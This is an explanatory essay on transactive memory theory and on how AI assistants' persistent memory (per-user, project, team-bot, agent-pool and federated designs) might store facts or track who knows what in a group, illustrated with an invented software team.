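# Persistent AI memory as part of a group's distributed knowledge system

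## What is a transactive memory system, and where does an AI assistant enter it?

A transactive memory system consists of the knowledge that a group's members hold, their shared awareness of who knows what, and the communication that keeps the knowledge usable. The theory explains how a couple, a surgical team or an office can remember more than any one member. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed it in 1985, in a chapter on close relationships. Researchers have since applied it to other groups, and *Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) lists studies of air traffic controllers, anaesthesia teams, consultants and daycare staff. Some groups now also keep part of their knowledge in AI assistants that retain information from one conversation to the next. These assistants might add to or displace what members do for one another's memories.

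Older social theorists such as Rousseau, Hegel and Durkheim wrote about groups as if they had a mental life of their own. That idea was out of favour by the 1980s, but Wegner kept the observation behind it, that groups remember, and gave it a less mysterious mechanism. Each memory stays in one person's head, and the group's memory is larger than any member's because people know whom to ask and do so.

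### Stores and directories

Everyone has some metamemory, which is knowledge of what they know and where other knowledge is kept. It lets a person feel sure of knowing a name before recalling it, or remember that a phone number is in the address book. In a group, each person's metamemory also includes a directory, which is a record, usually unwritten, of who knows what.

Two computers with separate memories can share what they store if each keeps an abbreviated record of what is in the other, and Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) pointed out that people can do the same. The record has to be current, but it need not be detailed, because a rough idea of what someone else knows is enough to get the details from them.

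Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana, an invented team of four, run a small company that makes booking and billing software for clinics. Ana deals with the clinics, Ben writes the billing code, Chen looks after the data that the clinics send in, and Dana handles contracts. Ana could not explain how the data import works, and most days she doesn't need to, as long as she remembers that Chen is the person for data. Each of the others also has a mental directory of who knows what, and the four directories may disagree. If Ben once repaired a broken import while Chen was on holiday, Dana may still think of Ben as the person for data.

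The system's structure consists of individual memories and directories. The 1985 chapter also described its processes, which Lewis and Herndon complain that later researchers tend to forget. These are encoding, storage and retrieval, the same stages as in individual memory, but carried out between people. A group encodes information when its members take it in and settle, often without discussion, who will be responsible for it. That person stores it, and retrieval means finding the right person and getting the information back. Information can be lost or changed along the way, as in one person's memory, and a group has more places for that to happen.

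### One question on its way through the team

Wegner (1995) returned to the computing comparison in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, identifying three tasks that arise in linking either computers or people's memories: updating the directory, allocating new information, and coordinating retrieval.

People update the directory by learning who knows what. They tell each other what they are good at, watch each other work, and guess. In a 2003 study that Lewis and Herndon describe, Hollingshead and Fraidin found that people used gender stereotypes to infer what a partner knew, and that this inference affected how the pair divided responsibility for remembering. So a directory can start out wrong and still shape what each person learns. In Ana's team, contracts went to Dana because she had once worked in a law office, and Chen became the data person after he spent a weekend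 rescuing a failed import.

Allocating information means passing a new item to the member responsible for that kind of information. Suppose a clinic called Northside writes to Ana that its appointment records for each month are not complete until the third of the following month. Ana forwards the message to Chen and forgets it. Chen asks Ben to move Northside's invoices from the first of the month to the fifth, and Ben does so without asking why. Ana can forget the message because Chen will remember it, but this depends on her having picked the right person and on Chen accepting the job. Incentives also matter. Hollingshead found in 2001 that whether pairs divided up the remembering depended on whether the task rewarded them for remembering different things or the same things.

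Coordinating retrieval means planning whom to ask. A year later, Northside asks whether its invoices could go out on the first again. Ana doesn't know why the date changed, but her directory connects invoices with Ben, so she asks him first. Ben can change the date in ten minutes, but he remembers that Chen wanted the current one, so he sends Ana to Chen, who explains about the incomplete records. Ana then asks Dana what the contract allows. Dana says the team may bill an estimate and correct it the following month, so Northside can get estimated invoices on the first.

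Nobody on the team knew that answer in the morning. Lewis and Herndon, following the 1985 chapter, use the word "integrations" for new knowledge that appears when members find a link between things they each knew separately. Ana's search also updates her directory, since she now knows that Chen may know the reason for a billing date. In the theory, the structure continually guides members' searches, which in turn revise it.

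Ben could easily have forgotten Chen's request and changed the date. Northside's invoices would then have gone out with appointments missing, even though the team still had every fact it needed. A list of what the four of them know would not reveal this weakness, because it lies in how information gets from one person to another.

### Why everyone knowing the same thing is something else

Team researchers also study shared mental models, in which members hold the same knowledge, such as a common picture of the task and the order of its steps. A crew that has drilled an emergency procedure until everyone knows all of it has a shared mental model of it. A transactive memory system also needs some common knowledge, chiefly the directory, but most of its value comes from knowledge that only some members have. If all four people on Ana's team knew everything about Northside, they would never need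 to ask one another about it, and each would have less room for other knowledge.

This is why Lewis and Herndon object to the popular shorthand that defines the whole system as a shared understanding of who knows what. A researcher who measures only that understanding could find strong agreement in a group whose members all know the same few things. The shorthand is common even among specialists. Argote and Ren (2012) use it in *Transactive Memory Systems*, a commentary on why some firms adapt better than others, though they go on to describe the specialization it leaves out.

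Argote and Ren also contrast transactive memory systems with routines. A routine for assembling a product lists steps that any competent worker can follow. A transactive memory system depends on particular people, such as Chen, and on what the others know about them, so member turnover harms it more.

### The radio experiments

Liang, Moreland and Argote brought the theory into work groups with a laboratory experiment in 1995. Small groups learned to assemble a radio. Members of some groups trained together, while members of others each received the same training alone. The groups that had trained together collectively recalled more of the procedure, coordinated their work better and made fewer errors.

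Judges also watched videotapes of the groups at work and rated three signs of a transactive memory system: how far members specialized in remembering different parts of the assembly, how well they worked together, and how much they trusted one another's knowledge of the radio. Lewis and Herndon report that the researchers attributed the benefit of joint training to a transactive memory system.

But joint training also lets people get to know and perhaps like each other, and gives them practice in talking about the task. To examine the role of familiarity, Moreland and colleagues ran a 1996 follow-up in which some groups whose members had trained apart did a team-building exercise before the task. Those groups still did worse than the ones that had trained together.

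In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky tested whether communication explains the benefit of joint training. They trained group members without letting them interact, then gave them feedback that ranked each member's skills in the different parts of the task. This feedback, in effect a ready-made directory of who was good at what, raised both the groups' transactive memory scores and their performance. That result is hard to explain if the benefit of joint training comes only from practice in talking to one another.

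Talking still matters. *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems* (Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 64 empirical studies and concluded that these systems form through communication about expertise. The two findings are compatible if what matters is knowing who is good at what. People usually learn this through conversation, but a list from an outsider can sometimes stand in. A list can't do everything conversation does, though. Ana won't learn from it that Ben's invoice date depends on something Chen knows unless somebody thought to write that down.

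Assembling a radio also suits the theory unusually well, because the work divides into parts, everybody wants the same outcome, and it is easy to tell whether the radio works. The experiments are good evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled how people learned about one another, but weaker evidence about how large the benefit would be in an office with several projects and no agreed measure of success.

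### Specialization, credibility and coordination

The judges' three ratings became the standard way to describe a working transactive memory system. Specialization means that each member knows things the others don't. Credibility means that members trust that what the others know is correct. Coordination means that members can combine their knowledge smoothly when they work together.

Argote and Ren describe how specialization, trust and coordination strengthen one another. When Chen's answers about data turn out well, the others come to trust him and send him whatever they hear about data, so he learns more and they can safely learn less. They also know whom to count on for what, which makes joint work easier. The same loop explains how a group becomes dependent on one person without deciding to. It can also lead to misplaced trust, because trust in Chen grows when his answers seem right,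 and Ana often can't check them.

Using judges and videotapes, as laboratory studies do, is impractical in most workplaces. In *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, Lewis (2003) therefore developed a 15-item survey that team members answer about their own team on a five-point scale. She tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of MBA students and 27 teams from technology companies. According to UC San Diego's summary of the instrument, its reliability coefficients are above .80 for both individuals and whole teams. These coefficients, which have a maximum of 1, show how closely the answers to related items agree, so they indicate that the survey is consistent but not that it measures the right thing.

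### What the survey can and cannot measure

Lewis and Herndon argue that many researchers misuse the survey, which Lewis developed, by treating specialization, credibility and coordination as the parts of a transactive memory system, when they are only signs of one. The parts are the organised store of knowledge and the processes that work on it, and the survey measures neither directly.

Their argument depends on the statistical model behind the survey, which treats the transactive memory system as an unobserved quantity. Each of the three scores reflects that quantity plus influences of its own. In this model, the scores rise and fall together only because they share that cause, so they are unrelated once an analyst controls for it.

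A single score therefore means little, because a team can coordinate very well through a strict hierarchy or a detailed schedule even if its members hardly know who knows what. Researchers can infer a transactive memory system only when all three signs appear together. Even then, a high coordination score does not measure how efficiently members retrieve knowledge from one another. To measure that, researchers have to study the retrieval itself, as some laboratory studies do.

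There is also the matter of whether members are right. Credibility measures trust. A team could trust Chen completely on a subject where he is badly out of date, and its answers to the survey would look healthy. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, proposed three properties that come closer to this worry:

- accuracy, or how correct members' beliefs about one another's expertise are;
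- sharedness, or how far members have the same picture of the system;
- validation, or how far members actually take part in it.

On their account, a system works best when all three are high. In *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, Austin (2003) studied established, continuing groups using a measure that combined how much members knew, how specialized they were, how far they agreed about who knew what, and whether those beliefs were correct. This measure takes more work than a 15-item survey, but it can detect when a group agrees on the wrong expert.

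Other critics doubt that adding up individual survey answers can capture something that exists between people. King (2017), in *Measuring Transactive Memory Systems Using Network Analysis*, proposed network measures instead. Barnier, Klein and Harris (2018), in *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, identify two difficulties that go back to Wegner. It is unclear when researchers should treat the person as the unit of memory and when they should treat the pair or family as the unit. It is also hard to show that a group's memory is emergent, meaning that the group remembers something beyond the sum of what its members would remember separately. A survey of members' opinions about their team is poorly suited to resolving either difficulty.

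### Does it make groups perform better?

Groups with well-developed transactive memory systems mostly perform better. *Transactive Memory Systems 1985–2010* (Ren and Argote, 2011) reviews 76 papers, and Lewis and Herndon describe the link with performance as consistently positive in the laboratory and in the field. The successes include consulting, product assembly and software development. Argote and Ren add that groups with well-developed systems have also been more creative, and they cite a simulation in which such systems were more useful when problems changed and knowledge went out of date than when problems stayed the same. A group that knows who knows what can at least find the right people for a new problem, even though a fixed division of knowledge might seem a handicap when problems change.

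The field evidence needs more caution than the experiments because a team that is doing well has reason to think highly of its members' knowledge. A survey that finds both trust and good results therefore doesn't establish which caused the other.

Lewis and Herndon predict that the benefit will vary with the kind of work. They expect the largest gains where a task splits into parts that need different skills, members want the same outcome, and a correct answer is recognisable once somebody finds it. Northside's invoice question has all of these features. A decision about the company's logo has few of them, and a range of expert opinion might only prolong the argument. The essay offers these predictions for others to test, but they fit the studies it reviews, which found strong links between transactive memory and performance in assembly work and weaker ones elsewhere.

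Some studies point to more basic problems with transactive memory systems. Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak studied security professionals whose goals did not match, and argued that such experts may keep useful knowledge to themselves, which would limit the value of knowing who has it. Emergency response groups with shifting membership have achieved high levels of coordination without the usual features of a developed transactive memory system. Skilton and Dooley argued that people who work together repeatedly can form fixed ideas about one another and settle too quickly on a poor solution to a creative task. People save effort by relying on their directory of who knows what without checking it, but this also lets the directory become outdated.

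### The store, the directory, or both

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that uses a model trained on large amounts of text to respond to requests in ordinary language. Persistent memory is information that the assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Wegner and his colleagues recognised that people also store things outside their heads, for example in notebooks. A notebook takes no part in the exchange between members, but an assistant can answer Ana's question and save something from her reply, so it is less clearly outside the system. Suppose the four colleagues share one assistant. If its memory contains the fact that Northside's records are complete only on the third of the month, it serves as part of the store, and Ana can get the explanation without speaking to Chen. If it contains only "Chen looks after clinic data", it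 serves as part of the directory, much like the skill rankings that Moreland and Myaskovsky gave their groups, and Ana still has to ask him. A single stored item, or memory entry, can also do both. For example, "Chen confirmed in March that Northside's records are complete on the third" gives Ana the fact and the name of someone who would know if it has changed.

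## How does an assistant's persistent memory work, and who shares it?

When an assistant saves a memory entry, the software around the language model stores it as text and adds it to the model's input when it looks relevant. The model usually stays the same. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer cycle for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent observes something, writes it down, checks it, organises it with what it already has, retrieves it and acts on it, and may later update or forget it. In the 435 works the paper reviews, researchers concentrated more on saving and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

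Whether Ben ever benefits from something Ana told an assistant depends on these steps, and also on whose memory the entry went into.

### From Ana's remark to the model's input

Suppose Ana is drafting a letter to Northside with an assistant and mentions that the clinic's appointment records for each month are not complete until the third of the next month. The software first has to pick that remark out of the rest of what she typed. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation, and users can also tell it to remember something. Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXSI (also known as xAI), also saves things without asking. Not every save shows up in the chat, so Ana may not know whether her remark was saved. For this reason, SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots* advises users who want to be sure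 a fact is saved to ask the Bot to remember it.

The software then has to write the entry in some form. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, give an unusually explicit one. They built a memory for several agents that serve the same user, and they define each item as

m = (u, o, t, s, c)

where u is the user, o is the agent that wrote the item, t is its type (profile, current task or conversation), s says whether it is private or shared, and c is the content. Ana's remark might become a shared task item with the content "Northside's monthly records are complete on the third of the next month". The format has a place for the agent that wrote this but none for the person at Northside who told Ana, or for the date. Those details are part of an entry's provenance, the record of where it came from, when, and through which steps. Ana would have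 to hope that they ended up in the content.

The next step is merging the new entry with existing ones. If the assistant already has an entry about Northside's invoices going out on the fifth, the software can keep the two apart, join them, or rewrite a summary to cover both. If the clinic's records are later complete on the second, the software can overwrite the old entry or mark it as replaced by the new one (known as supersession). It can also leave both in place, in which case a later search may find either. Ding and colleagues warn that summarising can remove the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, even when the summary does well on general tests of recall. For example, Ben can't set an invoice date from a summary that says only that Northside's data tend to arrive late.

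When one agent writes to memory and another reads from it, the reader may search before the new entry is in the index. Lum and Zhang point out that the answer then gets worse without any visible error. Their system numbers each write, and a search waits up to five seconds for all earlier writes for that user to finish before running anyway.

Weeks later, Ana asks when Northside's next bill should go out. The software compares her question with the stored entries, often using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for texts on similar subjects. In the system that Lum and Zhang built, a central layer collects the candidate entries, drops any that the requesting agent isn't allowed to see, and ranks the rest by relevance. It keeps at most ten, turns them into ordinary sentences because smaller models had trouble with the raw data format, and puts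 them in front of Ana's question. The model "remembers" only at this point, by reading a sentence about Northside in its input, much as if Ana had typed it again.

### How much the retrieval step matters

Lum and Zhang tested their system on invented users. One agent wrote down facts about the user, another wrote down the current task, and a third answered a vague question such as "What should I focus on next?" The researchers compared four ways of supplying the information on three older or smaller language models, running 150 trials for each combination. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

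With GPT-4o answering, the system scored 4.69 for its use of the user's profile. Putting the whole profile and task into the input scored 4.61 but took 19.2 seconds instead of 7.5. An ordinary search over the same material scored 1.84. The vague question resembled the task notes more than the profile, so the search tended to leave the profile out.

The fourth method used a memory product called Mem0 and scored 1.05. Lum and Zhang attribute that gap to how their own system orders writes and identifies users. But they had also set Mem0 to keep each agent's memories private, which alone could explain why the third agent had so little information. The size of the other gaps is uncertain too. A person who rated 24 of the GPT-4o answers gave ordinary search an average of 3.67, only half a point below the new system, whereas GPT-5.4 had given ordinary search 2.17. So the test supports selecting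 entries carefully over including them all, mainly because it is faster, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary search fails badly.

### Notes, profiles, searches and files

The simplest form of persistent memory is a saved note, which is how Claude's memory currently works. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic's announcement of an August 2026 update, describes a list of short files, one for each topic, that the user can read and edit. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation can start from the new date. Notes leave out whatever the software didn't save, as well as the context of the remarks it did save. Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't delete the notes from it, so a note can remain after the only record of why somebody made the remark is gone.

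A running profile is a summary that the software keeps rewriting. Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, combines a user's conversations into one summary every 24 hours. This summary gives the model a general picture at the start of each conversation, but facts from earlier the same day may be missing, and details tend to disappear as new material is added. Users can avoid the delay by telling Claude what to change.

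The Chinese technology company Tencent builds its user profile in four layers, from raw conversation to a stable description of the user. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, reports that adding this description raised accuracy from 48% to 76% on Tencent's own test of whether an agent still applied its stored information about a user after long use. The test covers one agent's picture of one person, so it can't show whether a team benefits.

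When asked, Claude can search a user's past chats, add the relevant passages to its input, and link to the chats they came from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The passages keep their original wording, so no details are lost to summarizing, but Claude finds them only if it runs a search and the query resembles what somebody said at the time. Ana might search for "invoice date" and miss a conversation in which she wrote only about "incomplete records".

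Shared files contain what people chose to write down, such as a style guide or a price list. They can be exact, and everyone can read the same text, but they will include the reason for Northside's invoice date only if somebody thought to add it. Files also go out of date when nobody edits them. SpaceXSI recommends keeping changeable facts in their source systems and asking the Bot to open the current data before an important decision. In Ana's team, Chen would maintain a schedule and the assistant would remember where it is.

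Most products combine several of these forms, so "the assistant remembers" can mean quite different things even within one product.

### One user, one project or the whole team

A team plan for an assistant doesn't necessarily include shared memory. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can switch memory on for the organisation, but each user's entries belong to that user, and Anthropic says owners can't view or edit them. If Ana tells Claude about Northside's records, Ben's Claude won't have that information.

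Personal memories can still contain a lot of team knowledge. Claude saves facts about the people a user works with, so Ana's entries may include "Chen looks after clinic data", while Dana's may name Ben instead, because she remembers him repairing the import. Each assistant would then have a copy of its own user's directory of who handles what, including the mistakes.

The August update extended Claude's memory to Claude Cowork, an agent for longer tasks such as preparing a budget, as long as Cowork runs in the cloud. In Anthropic's example, a user explains once how their team defines its metrics, and every business review Cowork then prepares for that user follows those definitions. A colleague who wants the same result has to explain the definitions again, and may explain them differently.

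OpenAI's plan for organisations also has memory. According to the *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, when someone merges a personal ChatGPT account with their company's workspace, their memories merge too. Knowledge from outside the job can therefore end up in the account they use at work.

Projects divide memory by subject. Each Claude project has its own memory space and summary, and a search inside a project covers only that project's conversations. This keeps irrelevant material away from the model. It also means that if Ana mentions a fact in a project about Northside's contract, the assistant may not have it when she opens another project about billing.

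One way to create a memory that covers a whole organisation is to have somebody write it. In AgentSpot, a product of the analytics company ThoughtSpot, an administrator enters the organisation's key facts and rules, and all its agents and workflows use them. ThoughtSpot's *AgentSpot administration* recommends doing this before new users arrive. This memory is close to a shared file, and it depends just as much on what the administrator knows.

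With Team Bots, SpaceXSI tries to combine a shared assistant with private conversations. One person sets up a Bot with files, app connections, stored credentials and skills (procedures it can repeat), and colleagues then use the same Bot. SpaceXSI said in its launch post, *Team Bots* (28 September 2026), that the Bot keeps separate memories for each user while drawing on the team's shared skills. By that description, Ana could tell the Bot about Northside's records, and Ben could ask it about them an hour later without learning what she had said.

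The arrangement, or at least the way it was described, soon became more complicated. Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), an October guide that draws on the company's documentation, lists a team memory alongside private notes for each person. By 12 November, SpaceXSI said that a Team Bot can learn things for the whole team if its owner or a Manager approves what it learns from teammates, and that what it remembers about working with a particular person stays private. If Dana owned the Bot, Ana's remark could now reach Ben, but only after Dana or a Manager had approved it.

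SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* says that anything the owner or a Manager adds to the Bot's files is available in every teammate's chat, although nobody can read anyone else's chat.

Whether a Team Bot can hold the group's directory is less clear. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) promises that a Bot learns how each person contributes, which sounds like knowledge of who knows what. But the November documentation rules out saving anything for the team that is about a user personally. "Chen looks after clinic data" is about both Chen and how the team works, and the two sources don't settle which rule would apply to it.

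A memory entry that belongs to one user can also reach other people. A user can bring a personal Grok Bot into a group chat, where it may draw on what the user told it privately, and everyone in the group can read its replies. SpaceXSI tells users to warn the Bot if something should stay out of the group.

### Pools that agents fill for other agents

A memory can also serve several AI agents, whether these work for one person, as in the experiment with invented users, or for a whole team. Tencent released a test version of such a system, Team Memory, in August 2026. It gives agents a common hub with four kinds of asset, which Kerner describes:

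- Chat Memory holds preferences, facts, decisions and past interactions.
- Skill holds procedures taken from finished work, which go through a review before anyone shares them.
- LLM-Wiki turns documents into linked pages.
- Code-Graph maps the parts of a program and how they depend on one another, so an agent can check what a change might break.

An agent gets only part of this. A research agent might receive market studies, while an agent that writes code receives the code map and product documents. New assets stay private until somebody shares them. Selecting assets for an agent keeps it from receiving irrelevant text, but whoever selects them has to foresee what the agent will need. An agent that helps Ben with billing could have the code map and the procedure for changing an invoice date but lack the Chat Memory that explains Northside's date. It could then make the change that Ben avoided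 only because he remembered Chen's request.

Kim and colleagues named a 2026 system Multi-Agent Transactive Memory. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes it as a shared repository where many agents store trajectories, or records of how they did their tasks, for other agents to reuse. One agent might work out how to import a clinic's badly formatted records, and another could follow the same steps a month later. Sundaresan also mentions Dhanyamraju and Raghav's memory for coding agents, which selected teams at one company use, though nobody has yet evaluated whether it helps them.

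Such a repository fits Wegner's theory less closely than the name suggests. Members of a human group can't read each other's memories, so they need a directory of whom to ask. An agent with access to a common repository needs to find the right record, and which agent wrote it matters little. The human members may not know that the record exists.

### Asking the other assistants instead

Hivemind, which Sundaresan published in November 2026, gives each person's assistant its own memory, and the assistants send one another questions. The design is federated, so no central store holds everyone's entries.

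A central store lets people search everything at once, is simpler to administer, and keeps an employee's knowledge available while that employee is asleep or on holiday. But its operator can see every entry, and Sundaresan suspects, without having tested it, that this would make people less willing to contribute. The federated design leaves people in charge of their own entries but makes knowledge harder to find, because different teams use different words for the same thing, a new network has few connections, and nobody can query a computer that is switched off.

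In Ana's team, Hivemind would work roughly as follows. Ana and Chen first agree to connect, and each chooses which subjects to share. A coordination server gives each of them a token, a signed digital pass that lists the subjects they may ask about. The other person can cancel it. Their programs then exchange short descriptions of those subjects, with four or five everyday labels for each, and refresh them daily. When the programs first connect, they also make a more detailed list of eight to twelve topics. Each program uses these lists as its directory.

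When Ana's assistant needs the reason for Northside's invoice date, it sends the question and the token through the server to Chen's program. That program searches Chen's memory without interrupting him and returns an encrypted answer, which Ana sees with Chen's name on it. The server can't read the question or the answer, but it has data on who contacted whom, when, and which subjects each pair shares.

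If Ana is connected only to Ben, his program may refer her assistant to Chen's. Ben also referred Ana to Chen when she asked him about the invoices in person, although he knew the date himself. Hivemind makes a referral when the person asked seems to have nothing on the subject. If Ben's assistant had saved only "Northside's invoices go out on the fifth", it could return that entry and the search might end there.

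Entries also move between users' programs more than the design's general description implies. To build the detailed topic list, Hivemind sends the contents of a shared subject to the other person's program, where a language model extracts the topics. Sundaresan acknowledges that the system can't stop a recipient from copying or passing on what they have legitimately received.

Hivemind handles two of the three tasks in Wegner's computer model, updating the directory and coordinating retrieval, but not allocation. The fact about Northside would stay in Ana's memory, because she heard it, unless she thought to forward it to Chen. Hivemind also has no signal for how far to trust an answer.

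Hivemind is a prototype, and nobody has measured whether it benefits an organisation. Sundaresan ran nine tests on a single computer with three invented memories, and all nine passed. In one, Hivemind matched a question about a "pharmaceutical compound registry" to the right records under "drug-discovery", although the two people's names for the subject had no words in common. The tests involved no real users and no comparison with another system. He proposes interviewing five to eight knowledge-management practitioners next, which would show whether they like the design but not whether groups remember more with it.

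The designs differ in how they divide the two parts of a group's memory, the facts themselves and the knowledge of who holds them. When several people or agents can read the same entries, they have less need to know who else holds a fact, but someone still has to know whom to ask when an entry is missing or looks wrong.

| Design | Example | Who holds the content | Who holds the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
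| Separate memory for each user | Claude on a Team plan | Each user's account | The members; each assistant may have a copy of its own user's version |
| Separate memory for each project | Claude projects | The project's memory space | The members, plus any names in the project's entries |
| Memory written by an administrator | AgentSpot | One memory for the organisation | The members, plus whatever the administrator includes |
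| One assistant for a team | Team Bots | The Bot's files, skills and approved team memory, with private memories for each user | Mostly the members; the rules on facts about individuals are unclear |
| Hub for a team's agents | Tencent's Team Memory | The hub | The hub, for which agent gets which asset; the members, for which person to ask |
| Pool filled by agents | Multi-Agent Transactive Memory | A central repository of agents' work | Agents look for a record, with little need to know who made it |
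| Federated memories | Hivemind | Each person's own memory | Each person's program, which lists what its contacts cover; the server knows which pairs share which subjects |

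## Can an assistant take a member's part in knowing who knows what?

In most of these designs, members still have to know whom to ask. They also use that knowledge to help one another, as Ben did when he sent Ana to Chen about Northside's invoices. An assistant with persistent memory could do some of this, but there is little direct evidence of how well, because most studies of AI in transactive memory systems looked at assistants that kept nothing between conversations or at older, single-purpose machines.

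*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. The researchers interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for writing, programming, data analysis and similar work, 11 of them daily or almost daily. They compared what people described with specialization, credibility and coordination among human colleagues. The interviews averaged 29 minutes. The paper doesn't give the interview dates or the assistants' versions. The participants' accounts suggest that the assistants either had no persistent memory or weren't using it, so some of the findings may result from the lack of a feature that many products now have.

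### Learning who is good at what

Meske and colleagues use "specialization" to mean recognising what a partner is good at, which is part of keeping a directory. Their interviewees had learned this about their assistants. They gave the assistants text to polish or code to repair, but were wary of their scientific facts and quotations. The assistants also adapted to their users, but only within a chat. One man said that opening a new chat was "always like a restart", whereas his colleagues already knew his work and views.

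The researchers concluded from this that generative AI has only a temporary metamemory, which ends with the conversation. Much of that conclusion no longer holds for assistants with persistent memory. If Chen mentions once that he looks after the clinics' data, Claude can save a note about it and skip the basics the next time he asks about an import.

But a member's directory covers everyone else in the group. Where each user has a separate memory, what Chen says about himself reaches only his own assistant, so persistent memory helps an assistant know its user well before it helps it know the group. A shared memory could add information about the other members if its rules allow entries about who does what.

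Specialization in the fuller sense, where each member holds what the others don't, is also difficult because nobody assigns an assistant a subject. When a team makes Chen responsible for data, he knows that he has the job, and the others can guess what he will remember. An assistant saves whatever its software selects. Its memory may contain a clinic's record dates, somebody's preferred letter style and half of an old plan, and the team can't tell from outside what is there.

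*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, an article about training clinical teams, warns that people may never get information held by an AI if they don't know to ask for it. Ben has no reason to ask the team's assistant about Northside's records if he never heard that Ana had mentioned them. The members' own directories therefore need an entry for the assistant, which is hard to keep current when the assistant's memory changes with every conversation.

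Akgun and Toker have developed a questionnaire about transactive memory between a person and generative AI. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), it covers the three dimensions from Lewis's survey and adds how well users think the AI can think and remember, and how familiar they are with such tools. Like Lewis's survey, it records people's impressions, so Ana might give high ratings to an assistant that remembers all of her preferences but confuses Ben with Chen.

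### Trusting and checking

The interviewees trusted their assistants most with material they had already checked themselves, such as a text that only needed better wording, and least with new facts. One man complained that AI "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". The interviewees kept using their assistants anyway and checked the results.

Meske and colleagues find this odd because the theory would lead them to expect people to drop an unreliable source. They propose that a person's metamemory also holds "trust markers", which prompt the person to check information from a particular source. People may well keep such markers for colleagues too, since Ana can rely on Ben for code without taking his word on contracts. The interviews may also make human colleagues look more reliable than they are. One woman said she accepted what her supervisor told her because he was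 so much smarter than she was, which explains why she didn't check but doesn't show that he was right.

Persistent memory would probably change the checking very little. People checked because the assistants had made things up, and an assistant that remembers its user can still make things up. Memory might help with facts about the group itself. If the assistant has stored Chen's confirmation that Northside's records are complete on the third, it doesn't have to guess, but Ana then has to ask Chen whether that is still true.

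Trust in an assistant may also depend on how well the people around it work together. In *Transactive memory systems in superteams*, McWilliams and Randolph (2024) surveyed members of virtual teams in the United States who used an intelligent assistant with their collaboration software. People who reported a stronger transactive memory system trusted the assistant more, and those who trusted it more reported more knowledge sharing. Trust in the assistant and knowledge sharing were both strongly linked to how far people applied what their teams knew.

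These links, like those in other surveys of transactive memory, don't establish causation. The assistants were also probably simpler than current ones, because the survey was already in preparation when McWilliams and Randolph (2022), in *Superteam Transactions*, described the assistant as a team member with special characteristics.

The survey also did not compare trust in the assistant with trust in colleagues. If people share what they know because they trust one another, and they also happen to trust the assistant, a statistical model that includes only trust in the assistant will overstate its effect. In *Trust in AI-Augmented Virtual Teams*, McWilliams and Randolph (2026) propose a study that measures the two separately, but they have no results yet.

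### Waiting for someone to ask

The human started nearly all the exchanges that participants described to Meske and colleagues. Participants compared the assistant to an employee or a service provider, and one said that it "only ever reacts to what I give it". A colleague who knows your expertise may come to you with a question, or disagree with you and take the discussion somewhere new, but the assistants did neither. Sharing documents was also one-sided. People uploaded a file or pasted in some code and got a summary or a correction back, but they missed being able to discuss the material properly.

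Memory alone would not change this. Suppose the team's assistant has an entry about Northside's incomplete records, and Ben moves the invoices back to the first of the month in the billing software. The entry won't help Ben unless a program looks it up at that moment and warns him. An assistant needs a trigger, such as a schedule or a change in a file, to start an exchange.

Much older systems had such triggers. Hopf, Nahr and colleagues examined two coaching apps in a research project they began in 2019 (*The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, 2025). MAX coached asthma patients aged 10 to 15 together with a family member and health professionals. PEACH ran a ten-week programme for adults who wanted to change a personality trait, for example to become more outgoing. It messaged users every morning and evening, and if they skipped an important task, it brought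 the task up again in a later conversation.

MAX even used a small directory, a record of which relative was supporting each child. It told the child when to do a task with that relative and texted the relative. Its designers had decided in advance that each child would have one helper and what the helper would do, so MAX never had to work out who was good at what. Still, these apps took the initiative every day, even with scripted dialogues and far less command of language than current assistants. The assistants in the interviews were therefore passive because of how companies had built them, and other designs can avoid this.

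An AI can also contribute to a group's thinking without starting an exchange. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, diagnosing and treating a simulated patient. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. All the staff had worked with it for at least six months. They consulted it by opening tabs on a screen and studying the data.

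The researchers coded 9,850 events and looked at what came directly after each one. They used z-values to measure how much more or less often one event followed another than chance would predict. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

| What came next | After consulting the ventilator, higher-performing teams | After consulting the ventilator, lower-performing teams | After asking a colleague, higher-performing teams | After asking a colleague, lower-performing teams |
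|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new idea about the diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Someone voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams differed from the others in what they did after consulting the ventilator, but not significantly in how often they consulted it. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt when they can point to a machine's data than when they rely on a colleague's word. The figures for asking colleagues may be negative because one question to a colleague often leads to another, and the analysis counted only the very next event. The study was also observational, so skilled teams may simply have been better at reading the data.

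In this case the staff did all the directory work. They knew from experience what information the ventilator provided and when to check it. An assistant that fits into a team in this way can be very useful without any information about who the team members are.

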